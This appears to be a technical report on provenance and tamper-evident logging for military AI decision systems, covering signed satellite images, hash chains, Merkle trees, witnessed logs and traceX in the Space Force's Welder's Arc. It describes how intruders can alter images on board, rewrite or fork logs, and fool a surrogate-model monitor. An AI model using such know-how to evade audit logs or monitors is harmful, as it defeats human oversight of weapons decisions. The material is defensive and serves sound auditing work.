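### How Content Credentials work

Images need a different method, because people legitimately change them after capture. Content Credentials is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for attaching a signed history to a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls the basic unit a manifest. For a photograph, a camera would create one roughly like this:

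1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when and where the camera took it.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, together with a hash that ties the claim to this picture.
3. It signs the claim. The assertions, the claim and the signature form the manifest.

An editor who later crops or resizes the picture adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. The edited picture would fail a strict hash check, but it can have its own signed record and a link to the original.

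A C2PA manifest, like a PROV record, can be trusted only as far as whoever wrote it. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, so a reader has to decide whether to believe the company or agency that signed the manifest.

A flaw in the signing device can also put a valid signature on a false picture. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera, but in 2025 someone discovered that the camera could combine an authentic photograph with other material and validly sign the result, according to the encyclopedia article *Content Credentials*. Nikon revoked the certificates that authenticate its signing keys. A trusted timestamp can show that a signature predates a revocation, but this helps little if the flaw was present from the beginning, because the older signatures are then doubtful too.

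Adoption is also voluntary (C2PA, 2025). Most genuine images have no credentials, so the lack of them is very weak evidence that an image is fake.

### Signed satellite images

Analysts have good reason to want signed satellite images, because machine-learning models can now generate convincing pictures of places and the public account of the Minab strike depends heavily on dated images of the school. If an operator had signed those images at capture, anyone could check that the fence and the soccer pitch were in the original and that nobody had changed the date. The signed date would also stay attached to the image, so a user could see at once that an image was seven years old.

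There is little public sign that satellite operators have adopted Content Credentials. A related ESA project, SITH, would record every organisation that handled Earth-observation data and use background checks and certifications to assess how trustworthy each one is. This could help a defence ministry that buys images through several intermediaries, but a list of reputable companies does not show that an image was sound when it left the satellite.

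### The OPS-SAT demonstration

In April 2023 a security team from the French defence company Thales showed that software on board a satellite could alter images before they reached the ground. ESA had invited the attack on OPS-SAT, a small satellite it operated for experiments, as part of a security conference in Paris. Space ISAC, a body through which the space industry shares information about threats, reports in *Analysis of Thales' Successful Compromise of ESA OPS-SAT Experiment* that the team changed images from the satellite's camera and masked selected areas of the ground while hiding its activity from ESA.

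ESA gave the team descriptions of the system and legitimate accounts on a satellite designed to run other people's software. A real attacker would have to obtain that access first, and many satellites don't let outsiders run software at all. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how likely an attack on a military satellite is, but it shows that an image can be false before any ground station receives it. If ESA's ground station had signed the altered pictures on arrival, every later check of the signature would have succeeded.

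The choice of where to sign determines which changes a check can detect.

| Place of signing | What a later check can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | Changes in the archive or on the way to the user | Changes on the satellite or the radio link |
| Satellite's main computer | The above, plus changes on the radio link | Changes by malicious software on that computer before signing |
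| Separate hardware next to the sensor | The above, plus changes by the main computer | Faults in the sensor or the signing hardware |

Crosby and Brenning of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, present a design of the last kind for imaging satellites. When the satellite captures an image, separate trusted hardware signs the content together with the time and location. Software that takes over the main computer, as on OPS-SAT, could still withhold or damage an image, but it could not make an altered one pass the signature check without obtaining the signing key or deceiving the signing hardware. The design must therefore also protect the key.

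However, most users want images corrected for viewing angle and terrain, not the sensor's raw output, and each correction invalidates the original signature. As with averaged telemetry, the operator could keep the signed raw image and a record of each processing step so that an auditor can repeat the work.

AI on the satellite complicates signing at the source. If the radio link can't carry every image, a model on board might send down only a short report, such as "ship at this position". The sensor's signature then covers an image that nobody on the ground has. The satellite could keep the signed images for a few days so that analysts could request a sample. Alternatively, the hardware could sign each image in small tiles, and the satellite could send down the signed tile that shows the ship.

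Other data on a spacecraft needs similar protection. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, the report of a 2025 seminar of 40 specialists, Abbasi, Falco and colleagues recommend that components inside a spacecraft authenticate the messages they send each other. A hijacked camera computer, for example, could then no longer impersonate the navigation unit, though it could still send false pictures under its own identity.

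### Decoys

A valid signature shows who sent the data, but a working sensor can still record something misleading. If a camera photographs a wooden decoy aircraft on a runway, the image is authentic, but a model may label the decoy a bomber. Moving the signing hardware closer to the lens doesn't help, because the deception takes place in front of the camera. A replayed navigation signal causes a similar problem, because the receiver accurately measures a real signal that someone has delayed.

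Decoys can be accidental, like the debris from Scud missiles that broke up in flight in 1991. The radar returns from the debris were real, so a signature on each one would have been valid but would not have shown which object was the warhead.

The best defence is to pair two sensors that respond to different physical effects, as NORAD did. A wooden aircraft may look real in a photograph but lack the heat of a recently used engine, and it may reflect radar differently. Signing both sensors' reports makes it harder for an intruder to forge the pair. The sensors need separate keys, because anyone who stole a shared key could forge matching reports.

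## How tamper-evident logs work and what they prove

A valid signature shows that a radar report is genuine, but anyone with access to a file of signed reports can still delete some of them. A tamper-evident log exposes such deletions, as well as later changes to the reports. The simplest version is a chain of hashes. Later designs add keys that the machine keeps replacing, a tree of hashes, and an outside witness, each to address a weakness of the chain.

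### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

- *h₁* = *H*(entry 1)
- *h₂* = *H*(*h₁*, entry 2)
- *h₃* = *H*(*h₂*, entry 3)

Suppose entry 1 records the creation of track 88, entry 2 the label "ballistic missile, 0.93", and entry 3 an officer's decision to reject it. If someone later changes 0.93 to 0.39, *h₂* changes, which changes *h₃*. An auditor who wrote down *h₃* at the time can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 1 would also change *h₃*.

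If nobody outside has a copy of the latest hash, someone can alter or delete the last entry without being detected, because no later entry depends on it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) on a simulated log of 10,000 actions by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain revealed the tampering at all of them except the last entry.

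The simulated intruder did not update the later hashes. A more careful intruder would recompute every hash from the altered entry onward, which requires no secret information, and the chain would then look intact.

### Replacing and erasing keys

To prevent this, the machine can use a secret key to make a tag for each entry, as Galileo's satellites do for their messages. But an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. The log therefore needs what is now called forward security, which means that an intruder who steals the current key still cannot forge earlier entries. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property.

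In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a cheap way to achieve it:

1. The logging machine agrees a first key, *A₁*, with a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. To write entry *j*, it computes the next hash in the chain and uses the key *Aⱼ* to make a tag for that hash.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, *Aⱼ₊₁* = *H*(*Aⱼ*), and erases *Aⱼ*.
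4. The trusted machine still has *A₁*, so it can later recompute every key and check every tag.

The toy calculation from the Galileo example would give the first three entries the keys 1234, 4221 and 5895. An intruder who arrives after the second entry finds only 5895. To forge the second entry, the intruder would need 4221, and could not work backwards to it if the keys were of realistic length. Galileo uses its keys in the opposite order so that a published key does not reveal the next one.

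The method suits a satellite that contacts the ground a few times a day. A machine with a fast, reliable link could instead send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Schneier and Kelsey treat the time between contacts as adjustable, and would shorten it when break-ins seem more likely.

An intruder might also cut off the last hour of the log and pretend it ended there. To prevent this, the machine finishes each log with a closing entry and then erases the final key. The intruder can't add a valid closing entry at an earlier point, because the key for that point no longer exists.

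Nothing protects the entries the machine writes after the break-in, because the intruder controls what they contain. The intruder can also destroy the whole log. The trusted machine will detect the loss, but only physical means, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, can prevent it.

### Merkle trees

To check that entry 3 belongs to a long hash chain, an auditor needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Here is a tree of eight entries:

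```
                        root
                 /                \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h1    h2  h3    h4       h5    h6  h7    h8
```

In this diagram h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on. The log's operator signs the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and the auditor does the rest:

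1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the signed root.

If anyone had changed entry 3, the last comparison would fail. The auditor never sees the other seven entries, which is useful when they are secret.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. A log of eight (2³) entries needs a proof of three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the longer proof is 640 bytes, small enough to send over a slow radio link.

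### Proving that a log has only grown

An auditor who saw the root last week also wants to know that the operator has added entries since then without rewriting old ones. Suppose the log had six entries last week and has eight now. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor makes two calculations:

- *H*(h1234, h56) must equal the old root.
- *H*(h1234, *H*(h56, h78)) must equal the new root.

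The same two hashes, h1234 and h56, appear in both lines. They cover all six old entries, so the new log must contain those entries unchanged and in the same order. This proof also takes only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

### Why a log needs witnesses

An operator could still keep two logs. After a disputed strike, for example, a command might show its own staff a log in which an officer dismissed a warning, and show investigators a copy that omits the dismissal. Each log would have a valid signature, and entries would only ever have been added to it. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, no check of a single log revealed any of ten such forks, but comparing the second log with roots of the first that had already been published elsewhere revealed them all.

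A witness is an independent party that countersigns the state of a log, so that the log's operator cannot show different versions to different people. The witness remembers the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for proof that the log has only grown, and signs if the proof is valid. Readers accept only countersigned roots. An operator keeping two versions of the log would need signatures on two conflicting roots, and an honest witness would refuse to sign the second.

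The witness handles only hashes, so an allied command or an inspector general's office could serve as the witness without access to the entries. Confirming that a witness is independent is harder. In *AIREP*, a protocol for recording AI decisions, Abak (2026) points out that one organisation can hold several keys, so different keys don't prove that the witnesses have different owners. A dishonest witness can also sign conflicting roots. Using several witnesses run by separate organisations and comparing what they signed reduces this risk.

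Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early form of witnessing in which machines record each other's latest hashes. If a radar and a command post did this, an intruder would have to alter both logs to hide a change.

The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last countersignature. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. At one event per second and one root per 100 events, the exposed period was 100 seconds. They put the cost for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. For a military log, publishing a root after every 100 events would reveal how busy the system was, so publishing on a fixed schedule would be safer.

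### Nitro and the race to sign an entry

Key erasure protects a log entry only if the machine signs it before an intruder takes control. Many logging programs first put entries in a queue, where an intruder can alter them before the machine signs them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which is built to close this gap on ordinary Linux computers.

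In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, an intruder breaks into a machine, gains full control and then tries to remove the traces from memory and disk. The break-in itself creates log entries, and Nitro has to sign them in the short interval before the intruder gains full control. Zhao and colleagues assume that the intruder cannot read the system's keys before gaining full control or recover a key that the system has overwritten. They also assume that the machine regularly sends its log to a trusted machine.

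The design has four main parts:

1. A small program in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, signs each event as it happens and immediately replaces the key.
2. Each processor core has its own key and signs its own entries, so the cores do not wait for each other. On a 36-core machine the secrets took up about 1.2 kilobytes. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, kept 3.2 megabytes of prepared keys in memory, which gave a thief more to find.
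3. Nitro merges each new tag into a running total and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of that total. If someone damages the log, the copies show the auditor how much of it is still sound. Encryption stops an intruder from deleting the latest entries and putting an older total back in place.
4. A compact format shortens the entries. In a simulation of a mail server they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux's standard logging program.

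Zhao and colleagues then ran Nitro and earlier systems under heavy load. The table shows the percentage of log data that each system lost in three of the seven tests. The second row is eAudit, a fast logger with no tamper evidence of its own, to which they added Nitro's signing method.

| System | Tamper-evident | Mail server | Reading and writing files | Compiling Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9 | 98.0 | 30.9 |
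| eAudit with signing added | Yes | 35.7 | 52.1 | 9.8 |
| eAudit | No | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 |

QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, increased the processor time for tasks by 16 to 895 per cent. Nitro did 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs such as a web browser.

These losses matter because a defence system is busiest during an attack, when its log is most valuable. A logger that drops nine entries in ten under load would leave investigators with very little, even if it protected the remaining entries perfectly. Even Nitro's 2 per cent loss could cause trouble, because if the machine signs an entry and then loses it in an overfull buffer, the auditor's check will fail just as it would if an intruder had deleted the entry. The second row also shows that adding signatures to a finished logger can severely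 reduce its performance, so a buyer should test the complete system at wartime load.

A variant, Nitro-R, removes near-duplicate entries before signing the rest. This cut the overhead by a further 24 per cent in the stress tests and 11 per cent with everyday programs. But for government facilities and critical infrastructure, Zhao and colleagues recommend the version that keeps every entry, because the filter can remove timing details.

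### What an AI decision record must contain

Nitro records operating-system events, such as a program opening a file. An investigator could learn from its log that a process read the model file at 04:12:10, but would need a record of the decision itself to learn why an officer saw the words "ballistic missile".

Recent proposals largely agree on what such a record should contain. Bindschaedler and colleagues list what the agent proposed, which rules checked the proposal, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed as a result. They also include the documents and code the agent used and who delegated the task. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) also ties each record to the computing environment and to its place in a larger log. The table applies these ideas to the invented track 88.

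| Item | What the entry would hold |
|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the model 3.2 file and of the software that ran it |
| Inputs | Version 1 of the track, every sensor report that the software read, including discarded ones, and the age of each |
| Settings | Alert threshold, any random seed, and the type of processor |
| Policy | A copy of the rules of engagement in force at that minute |
| Output | "Ballistic missile, 0.93", with the scores for the other labels |
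| Human action | The officer's name and authority, the screen contents, any dismissed warnings, the decision and its time |
| Result | The order sent, what the launcher did, and what sensors observed afterwards |

Abak notes that an AIREP record can name the policy behind a decision without preserving the version needed to apply it again. If the policy later changed, an investigator could not tell from the record what it allowed at the time of the decision.

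A typed name is weak evidence that a particular person approved an action, because anyone with access to the software could enter it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. An officer could create this signature with a smart card.

Images and model files are too large to copy into every entry, so each entry would hold their hashes and a separate archive would keep the originals. If the archive is lost, the log still proves that an image existed, but nobody can find out what it showed.

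Separate labelled fields also make a log much easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the moment when a safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the labelled field returned only the correct match.

### When a decision counts as recorded

Software can approve an action and write the log entry a moment later. This is fast, but if the power fails in between, the action has happened with no record of it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how much closing this gap slows the software. An earlier version of the software, RuntimeGuard-AI, came with performance claims that its prototype did not reproduce. Beshane rebuilt it as a smaller system whose claims anyone could test.

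RuntimeGuard-AI V2 checks a request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record is durable, meaning that the computer has confirmed writing it to permanent storage. The operator can choose a buffered mode, which returns the receipt before that confirmation, or one of two synchronised modes, which wait for it. Beshane tested the modes on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four requests in progress at a time.

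| Mode | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record, not durable | 0.14 | 27,193 |
| Data synchronised to storage | 16.0 | 240 |
| Data and file details synchronised | 16.0 | 244 |

Waiting for storage made recording about 112 times slower. The system writes records one at a time to keep them in order, and each write takes about 4 milliseconds. Four simultaneous requests therefore wait about 16 milliseconds each, and eight wait about 32.

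An officer who takes ten seconds to decide would not notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. But the defences that Piper of NORAD wants would respond within milliseconds, so the delay could exceed the time available to decide. A system that labelled 1,000 tracks a second would also fall behind if it wrote each label separately. It could write labels to storage in batches, as databases do, but each label would then have to wait for its batch. A sensible compromise might be to buffer routine labels but require a durable record before any order to fire.

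If a log write fails, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops, because carrying on would leave a gap in the record. Stopping is reasonable for a bank, but an air-defence battery under attack may have to fire with a broken log. The US commanders who left recorders off their Patriots faced a similar choice. Designers should decide before a war whether a system keeps running when its log fails.

"Durable" here means only that the record survives a power cut if the storage device works as documented. The record will not survive the destruction of the command post unless another site has a copy. Beshane also relies on an outside witness to detect forks, and the prototype does not include one.

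Grouping the records into a Merkle tree adds little processing time. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and the system can do it after the decisions have gone out.

### From decision to effect

A durable record of a decision doesn't show that anyone carried it out. AIREP therefore uses four separate kinds of record. For an interceptor launch they might look like this:

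- Decision: the officer authorises an interceptor against track 88.
- Control: the command post reports sending the order, or the launcher reports receiving it.
- Execution: the launcher reports firing.
- Effect: a sensor reports what happened to the target.

The launcher may have fired even if it reported no launch, so AIREP's checking software lists the execution as missing. The software also compares the hash of the authorised action with that of the executed one, which would expose a launch against track 89. Each effect record carries a label showing whether the observer was independent of whoever carried out the action. The Patriot computer's "probable kill" of 1991 would have been labelled "same executor", so anyone counting successes would have known that the observer was not independent.

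*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs a record of one AI agent's run into a sealed file that investigators can replay. In ten test scenarios, the system recorded every expected call to a model, but only about 65 per cent of the types of evidence each scenario required.

Abak defines carefully what each record establishes, but reports no speed measurements. NovaFabric collects more context, and it lost no files in a test with 314 machines, but its intake levelled off at about 62 requests a second. Both projects are experimental. For a weapon system, AIREP's separation of order, action and effect looks more useful, because different organisations often control each stage.

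### Registering signed statements under RFC 9943

Logs from different companies and agencies are hard to combine unless they share a format. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published one as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It is mainly for software suppliers, but it also covers statements about other products. It generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

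A contractor delivering a new missile-classification model could use it as follows:

1. The contractor, called the issuer, signs a statement that identifies the model by its hash and describes its training data and tests.
2. The issuer sends the statement to a transparency service, which runs the log.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy. This might, for example, accept statements only from approved contractors.
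4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains it. The standard's own example is a tree of eight entries with a proof of three hashes.
5. A radar site checks the statement and the receipt before it installs the model. It can do this without a network connection.

The service must also register its own policies in the log. An auditor can then see which rules applied on the day of registration and repeat the checks.

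If the contractor later discovers poisoned images in the training data, it should register a new statement about the same model. The old statement stays in the log and its receipt remains valid, so a radar site that checks only the old receipt would not learn of the problem. Sites that work offline therefore need regular deliveries of new statements.

RFC 9943 requires that everyone with access sees the same log, but lets each service choose how to do this. A defence ministry should ask who the witnesses are, or register important statements with several services. The standard allows a statement to carry several receipts.

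### False entries and missing ones

All these methods protect an entry only after someone has written it. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can seal a false record that passes every later check. A record can also be false without anyone forging it. In November 1979, a tamper-evident log at SAC would have preserved NORAD's warning of missiles that did not exist. Only an independent source, such as SAC's direct sensor displays, could have exposed the error.

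A log also cannot reveal an event that never reached it. If an officer gives an order by telephone, the serial numbers of the recorded orders will still run without a gap. One remedy is to require that an action be recorded before it can proceed. RFC 9943 advises users not to accept statements without a receipt from a service they trust, and a launcher could similarly reject orders without one. But a failed log could then block a legitimate launch, so commanders would need an emergency procedure that creates its own record.

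Such a rule does not cover decisions not to act, because an officer who reads a warning and ignores it sends no order for a launcher to reject. The display software therefore has to record that the warning appeared and how long it stayed on the screen.

### Replaying a decision

An investigator with the model, inputs and settings may not get the same output by running the model again. Some models choose among likely answers at random, so the output can differ each time unless the log includes the random seed. Small differences can appear even without deliberate randomness, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of addition can change the rounding. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A processor that divides the work differently may add numbers in a different order, which could move a score very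 close to the alert threshold across it.

A model can give a different output when it is run again, so the log has to contain the original output, and a different result on replay does not prove tampering. NovaFabric has a "mocked" replay mode that supplies the model's recorded responses instead of running it again. This worked in ten scenarios without calling a live model. But only two of ten runs that used outside tools finished, because NovaFabric did not yet supply the tools' recorded responses.

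A mocked replay shows what the rest of the system did with the model's label, but not why the model gave it. To look into that, investigators could run the real model 1,000 times on the recorded inputs. If it gives the recorded label 950 times, the label was typical. If it never does, they should suspect a missing input, a different model file or a false entry.

### Keeping the log secret

A complete log of a missile defence system would be valuable to a spy, since it would show what the sensors can see and when the software raises an alarm. Publishing only hashes does not always hide the log's contents. Abak warns that an outsider can guess short or predictable content, hash each guess and look for a match. For example, a country of one million square kilometres contains 100 million squares measuring 100 metres on each side. If an entry held only the hash of a target's grid square, a laptop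 could try every square within minutes. Adding a long random number to the coordinates before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

The size and timing of entries can also reveal information. Kao proposes records of a fixed size, because a longer record might reveal that it contains an image. An outsider could infer from a sudden burst of entries that an alert had begun. The system could hide this by writing encrypted dummy entries in quiet periods. Given NORAD's experience with filler messages in 1980, the dummies should have a format that nobody can mistake for a warning once they are decrypted.

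Investigators still need to read the relevant entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine encrypts each entry under its own key, which depends partly on the type of entry. The trusted machine can then give an investigator the keys to the radar entries but not to the intelligence reports. These keys let the investigator read the entries but not alter them undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues also use a separate key for each event, so an auditor examining three events out of a thousand gets three keys. However, their system derives all the keys for a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

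## Tracing data to decisions in a US space battle management prototype

Welder's Arc is a US Space Force prototype that turns observations of objects in orbit into threat assessments and recommended responses. More than 100 companies and research groups have contributed software to it and can keep their code private. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) presents traceX, a recording system that links each Welder's Arc recommendation to the data behind it and stores fingerprints of that data on a blockchain.

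### From observations to a recommended response

In 2023, the Space Force set up the Space Domain Awareness Tools, Applications and Processing (TAP) Lab, the lab behind Welder's Arc, in Colorado Springs. Space domain awareness means tracking objects in orbit and judging what they are doing. The lab works mainly on cyberattacks and on attacks against satellites by missiles from the ground or by other satellites that come close. Kane, in *TAP Lab Demo Day Highlights Power of Collaboration*, describes Welder's Arc as an entirely commercial system developed by four successive groups. Members took part voluntarily and at their own expense.

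*Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System* (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, 2025) describes a prototype with seven subsystems that together take in sensor readings and historical data, judge whether an object is hostile and recommend a response. In early 2025 the operator saw only the recommendation, not the series of decisions by different programs that had led to it. If an intermediate program made a mistake, the operator could not easily tell which one.

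### Why many suppliers make provenance hard

Companies that contribute to the lab keep their intellectual property. In *Automated, Collaborative Applications to Close Kill-chain Gaps*, Furlich, Crews and colleagues explain that a company can put its program behind an interface that accepts requests and returns answers without exposing the code. An outsider can then record the requests and answers. But if the company replaces its model or consults a private database, the record will show this only if the company reports it.

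The suppliers also use different programming languages, data formats and assumptions. MITRE's *Breakthroughs in Trusted Space Data* (2025), which summarises the research organisation's work with traceX's developer, therefore distinguishes the integrity of shared data from its understandability. If one program sends a distance in kilometres and the next reads it as metres, the hash will match but the threat assessment will be wrong.

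At first the programs contacted each other directly. 100 programs form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs, and every connection in use would have needed its own record. The number of suppliers has also kept growing. More than 400 companies took part in the lab's work over two years (Erwin, 2026, *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms*).

The developer, Space Protocol of Adelaide, Australia, worked with MITRE to adapt a manufacturing method from NIST IR 8536, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) is the framework's final version. Each company in a supply chain records what it received and what it passed on, and links its record to the previous company's. The operator of an electricity grid could then trace a component back to the chip maker one step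 at a time, while each company shares only the necessary facts and keeps its trade secrets. In Welder's Arc, sensor observations take the place of the chips, and recommendations take the place of the finished equipment.

### The message bus and its headers

Welder's Arc uses Apache Kafka, a message bus, to connect its programs. A program publishes its results to a named channel with a fixed message format, and any program that needs them subscribes to that channel. The bus gives traceX one place to collect records, provided that every supplier uses it. In early 2025, Pratti and colleagues still listed moving all the programs onto the bus as the next step.

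Every message has a header that names its parents, meaning the messages or outside data that the program used to produce it. The developers published this example for a calibrated telescope reading:

| Part of the message | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Identity | A unique message ID |
| Time of message | 6 December 2024, 12:34:56 |
| Origin | Space Protocol, subsystem 0 |
| Data | An object's position before and after calibration, with five reference positions |
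| Message hash | Begins 35443c |
| Internal parent | ID, data type and hash of the uncalibrated reading |
| External parent | Web address of a calibration service, the query sent to it, and a hash of its response |

The parents' hashes link the messages much like a hash chain, except that a message can have several parents and several children. However, the developers do not specify which parts of a message its hash covers. If the hash covers only the data, someone could replace the list of parents without changing the hash.

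The times in the example show why the message time alone is not enough. The telescope reading has its own time, stored as a count of seconds, which converts to 19:56 on 5 December, more than 16 hours before the message. But the query to the calibration service uses the message time to select the settings. These figures are probably placeholders, but in a real message they could mean that a program had corrected a reading with the next day's calibration. The header contains enough information for software to detect this.

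The example also has no field for the program's version or for the training data behind a model. Latif and colleagues write that the blockchain records "processing context" as well, but do not say what this includes. Without a version number, an investigator who finds a series of wrong labels could not tell whether they began with a software update.

### Data from outside the system

Welder's Arc takes much of its data from outside sources such as the Unified Data Library, a shared store of space-tracking data. These sources do not write traceX headers, so the program that fetches the data records the address, the query and a hash of the response.

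An investigator can repeat the query a year later and compare the hashes. If they match, the source still returns the same response. A mismatch may only mean that the source has since corrected an error, so someone has to keep a copy of each original response.

The list of parents also depends on the supplier's honesty, since each program reports its own inputs. The bus could provide a partial check by recording which channels a program had read, but this would not show whether the program had looked something up in the supplier's private database or which messages had influenced the result.

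### From a threat alert to the first observations

Latif and colleagues show a trace for a "Potential Threat" alert, but only in general terms. Observations pass through data fusion to threat models, which produce the alert. Furlich and colleagues give a more detailed case from the lab's first round in 2023, before traceX existed. In that case, several companies' programs looked for signs that object 48251, listed as unknown in the catalogue, was a working satellite.

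The table below shows how traceX might record a slightly simplified version of that case. The message labels are invented.

| Message | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Alert: the unknown object looks like a working satellite | C1, C2, C3, I1 |
| C1 | A machine-learning model's probabilities for satellite, rocket body or debris | O1 |
| C2 | Comparison of its brightness with that of known satellites | O1 |
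| C3 | Comparison of its orbit with those of known satellites | E1 |
| I1 | Classification from pictures that other satellites took | Outside: an imaging company's catalogue |
| O1 | Telescope observations | Outside: Unified Data Library |
| E1 | Orbit estimates | Outside: Unified Data Library |

An operator who doubts the alert could work backwards:

1. The header of A1 names four parents. The software fetches each one, recomputes its hash and compares it with the hash in A1.
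2. The headers of C1 and C2 both lead to O1, and that of C3 leads to E1.
3. The headers of O1 and E1 contain the queries to the Unified Data Library and the hashes of its responses. The operator can now see which observations the programs received and when the telescope made them.
4. The header of I1 leads to the imaging company, which could supply the pictures themselves.

The trace shows that C1 and C2 use the same observations, although Furlich and colleagues describe the models as providing multiple independent indications. If the library had attached another object's brightness readings to object 48251, both would be wrong. An operator who sees four signs of a working satellite should therefore count them as at most three independent signs. E1 may also come from the same telescope readings as O1, but the trace cannot show this because someone calculated the orbit before the data entered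 Welder's Arc.

This example has seven messages, but a real search might have to cover a million. Latif and colleagues promise in their abstract to trace a record of a million messages within milliseconds, and later in the paper to trace millions of messages within a second. They don't report a measurement for either figure.

They also propose a chatbot that would answer questions such as why the system preferred one sensor to another, with links to the stored records. An operator could use the links to check that the records are genuine, but the language model could still describe them wrongly. The headers contain only inputs and outputs, so if no program recorded its reason for preferring a sensor, the chatbot would have to guess.

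### What the blockchain stores

Whoever runs Kafka can delete messages or set them to expire, so its own history is not a reliable record. The developers therefore store a cryptographic commitment to each message, in effect a hash of its contents, on a permissioned blockchain, a type of ledger that only approved organisations maintain. Each organisation holds a copy, and together they agree on every new entry and the order of entries. The program that produced the message also signs it, and any recipient can compare the message with the commitment.

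The signatures use ML-DSA, a method that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A future quantum computer might be able to forge today's common signatures, and these records may have to remain credible for decades. The developers also worry that an adversary could collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but that threatens the data's secrecy, not the integrity of a ledger of hashes.

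It is unclear what else the blockchain contains. Latif and colleagues mention extracting training data from blockchain records, but an orbit cannot be recovered from a hash. Either the ledger holds the data itself, or a separate archive holds it and the ledger is used to check it. A separate archive would be better for a military system, because every organisation with a copy of the ledger could read any unencrypted data on it.

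### Predicting the quality of orbit estimates

Operators will rarely trace a result they have no reason to doubt, so traceX also includes software that looks for suspicious results. It uses a surrogate model, which learns to imitate another program from its inputs and outputs. This method suits Welder's Arc because it needs no access to the supplier's code.

The developers tried the method on uncorrelated tracks, which are observations that match no object in the catalogue. Such a track may belong to a satellite that has manoeuvred or is trying to hide. The process has four steps:

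1. A program estimates an orbit from the observations.
2. A separate program gives that estimate a quality score.
3. Several neural networks, trained on past results, predict what the score should be. The amount by which they disagree indicates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. If the real score is too far from the prediction, the system alerts someone or reconfigures the program.

Suppose the networks predict a score of 0.80 and typically differ from each other by 0.05. A real score of 0.78 would be unremarkable. A score of 0.40 would differ from the prediction by eight times the usual disagreement, so the system would raise an alert.

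Latif and colleagues trained their networks on six months of operational data with over 100,000 tracks. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones. When the developers fed in adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the system, it detected 94 per cent of the anomalous results. On real data, it detected declining performance 15 to 30 minutes earlier than the usual fixed-threshold monitoring. That would often be enough time to switch to another supplier's program.

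These are promising results, but the paper leaves out most of the test design:

- It does not say whether the networks had already seen the tracks behind the 0.94 figure. If they had, the figure is probably too high. A fair test might train them on the first five months and test them on the sixth.
- It gives neither the number nor the kind of adversarial inputs. If there were 50 anomalous results and the system found 47, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent. Crude attacks would also be easier to find than those of an enemy who knew about the monitor.
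- It does not give a false-alarm rate. The data amounts to about 550 tracks a day. If 1 per cent of the results were anomalous, the system would find about five of them each day. If it also flagged 5 per cent of the normal results, it would add about 27 false alarms.
- It does not say how many declines in performance the 15-to-30-minute figure covers. Two or three would be too few to rely on.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, because predictions that were all 0.2 too high would correlate just as well with the real scores.

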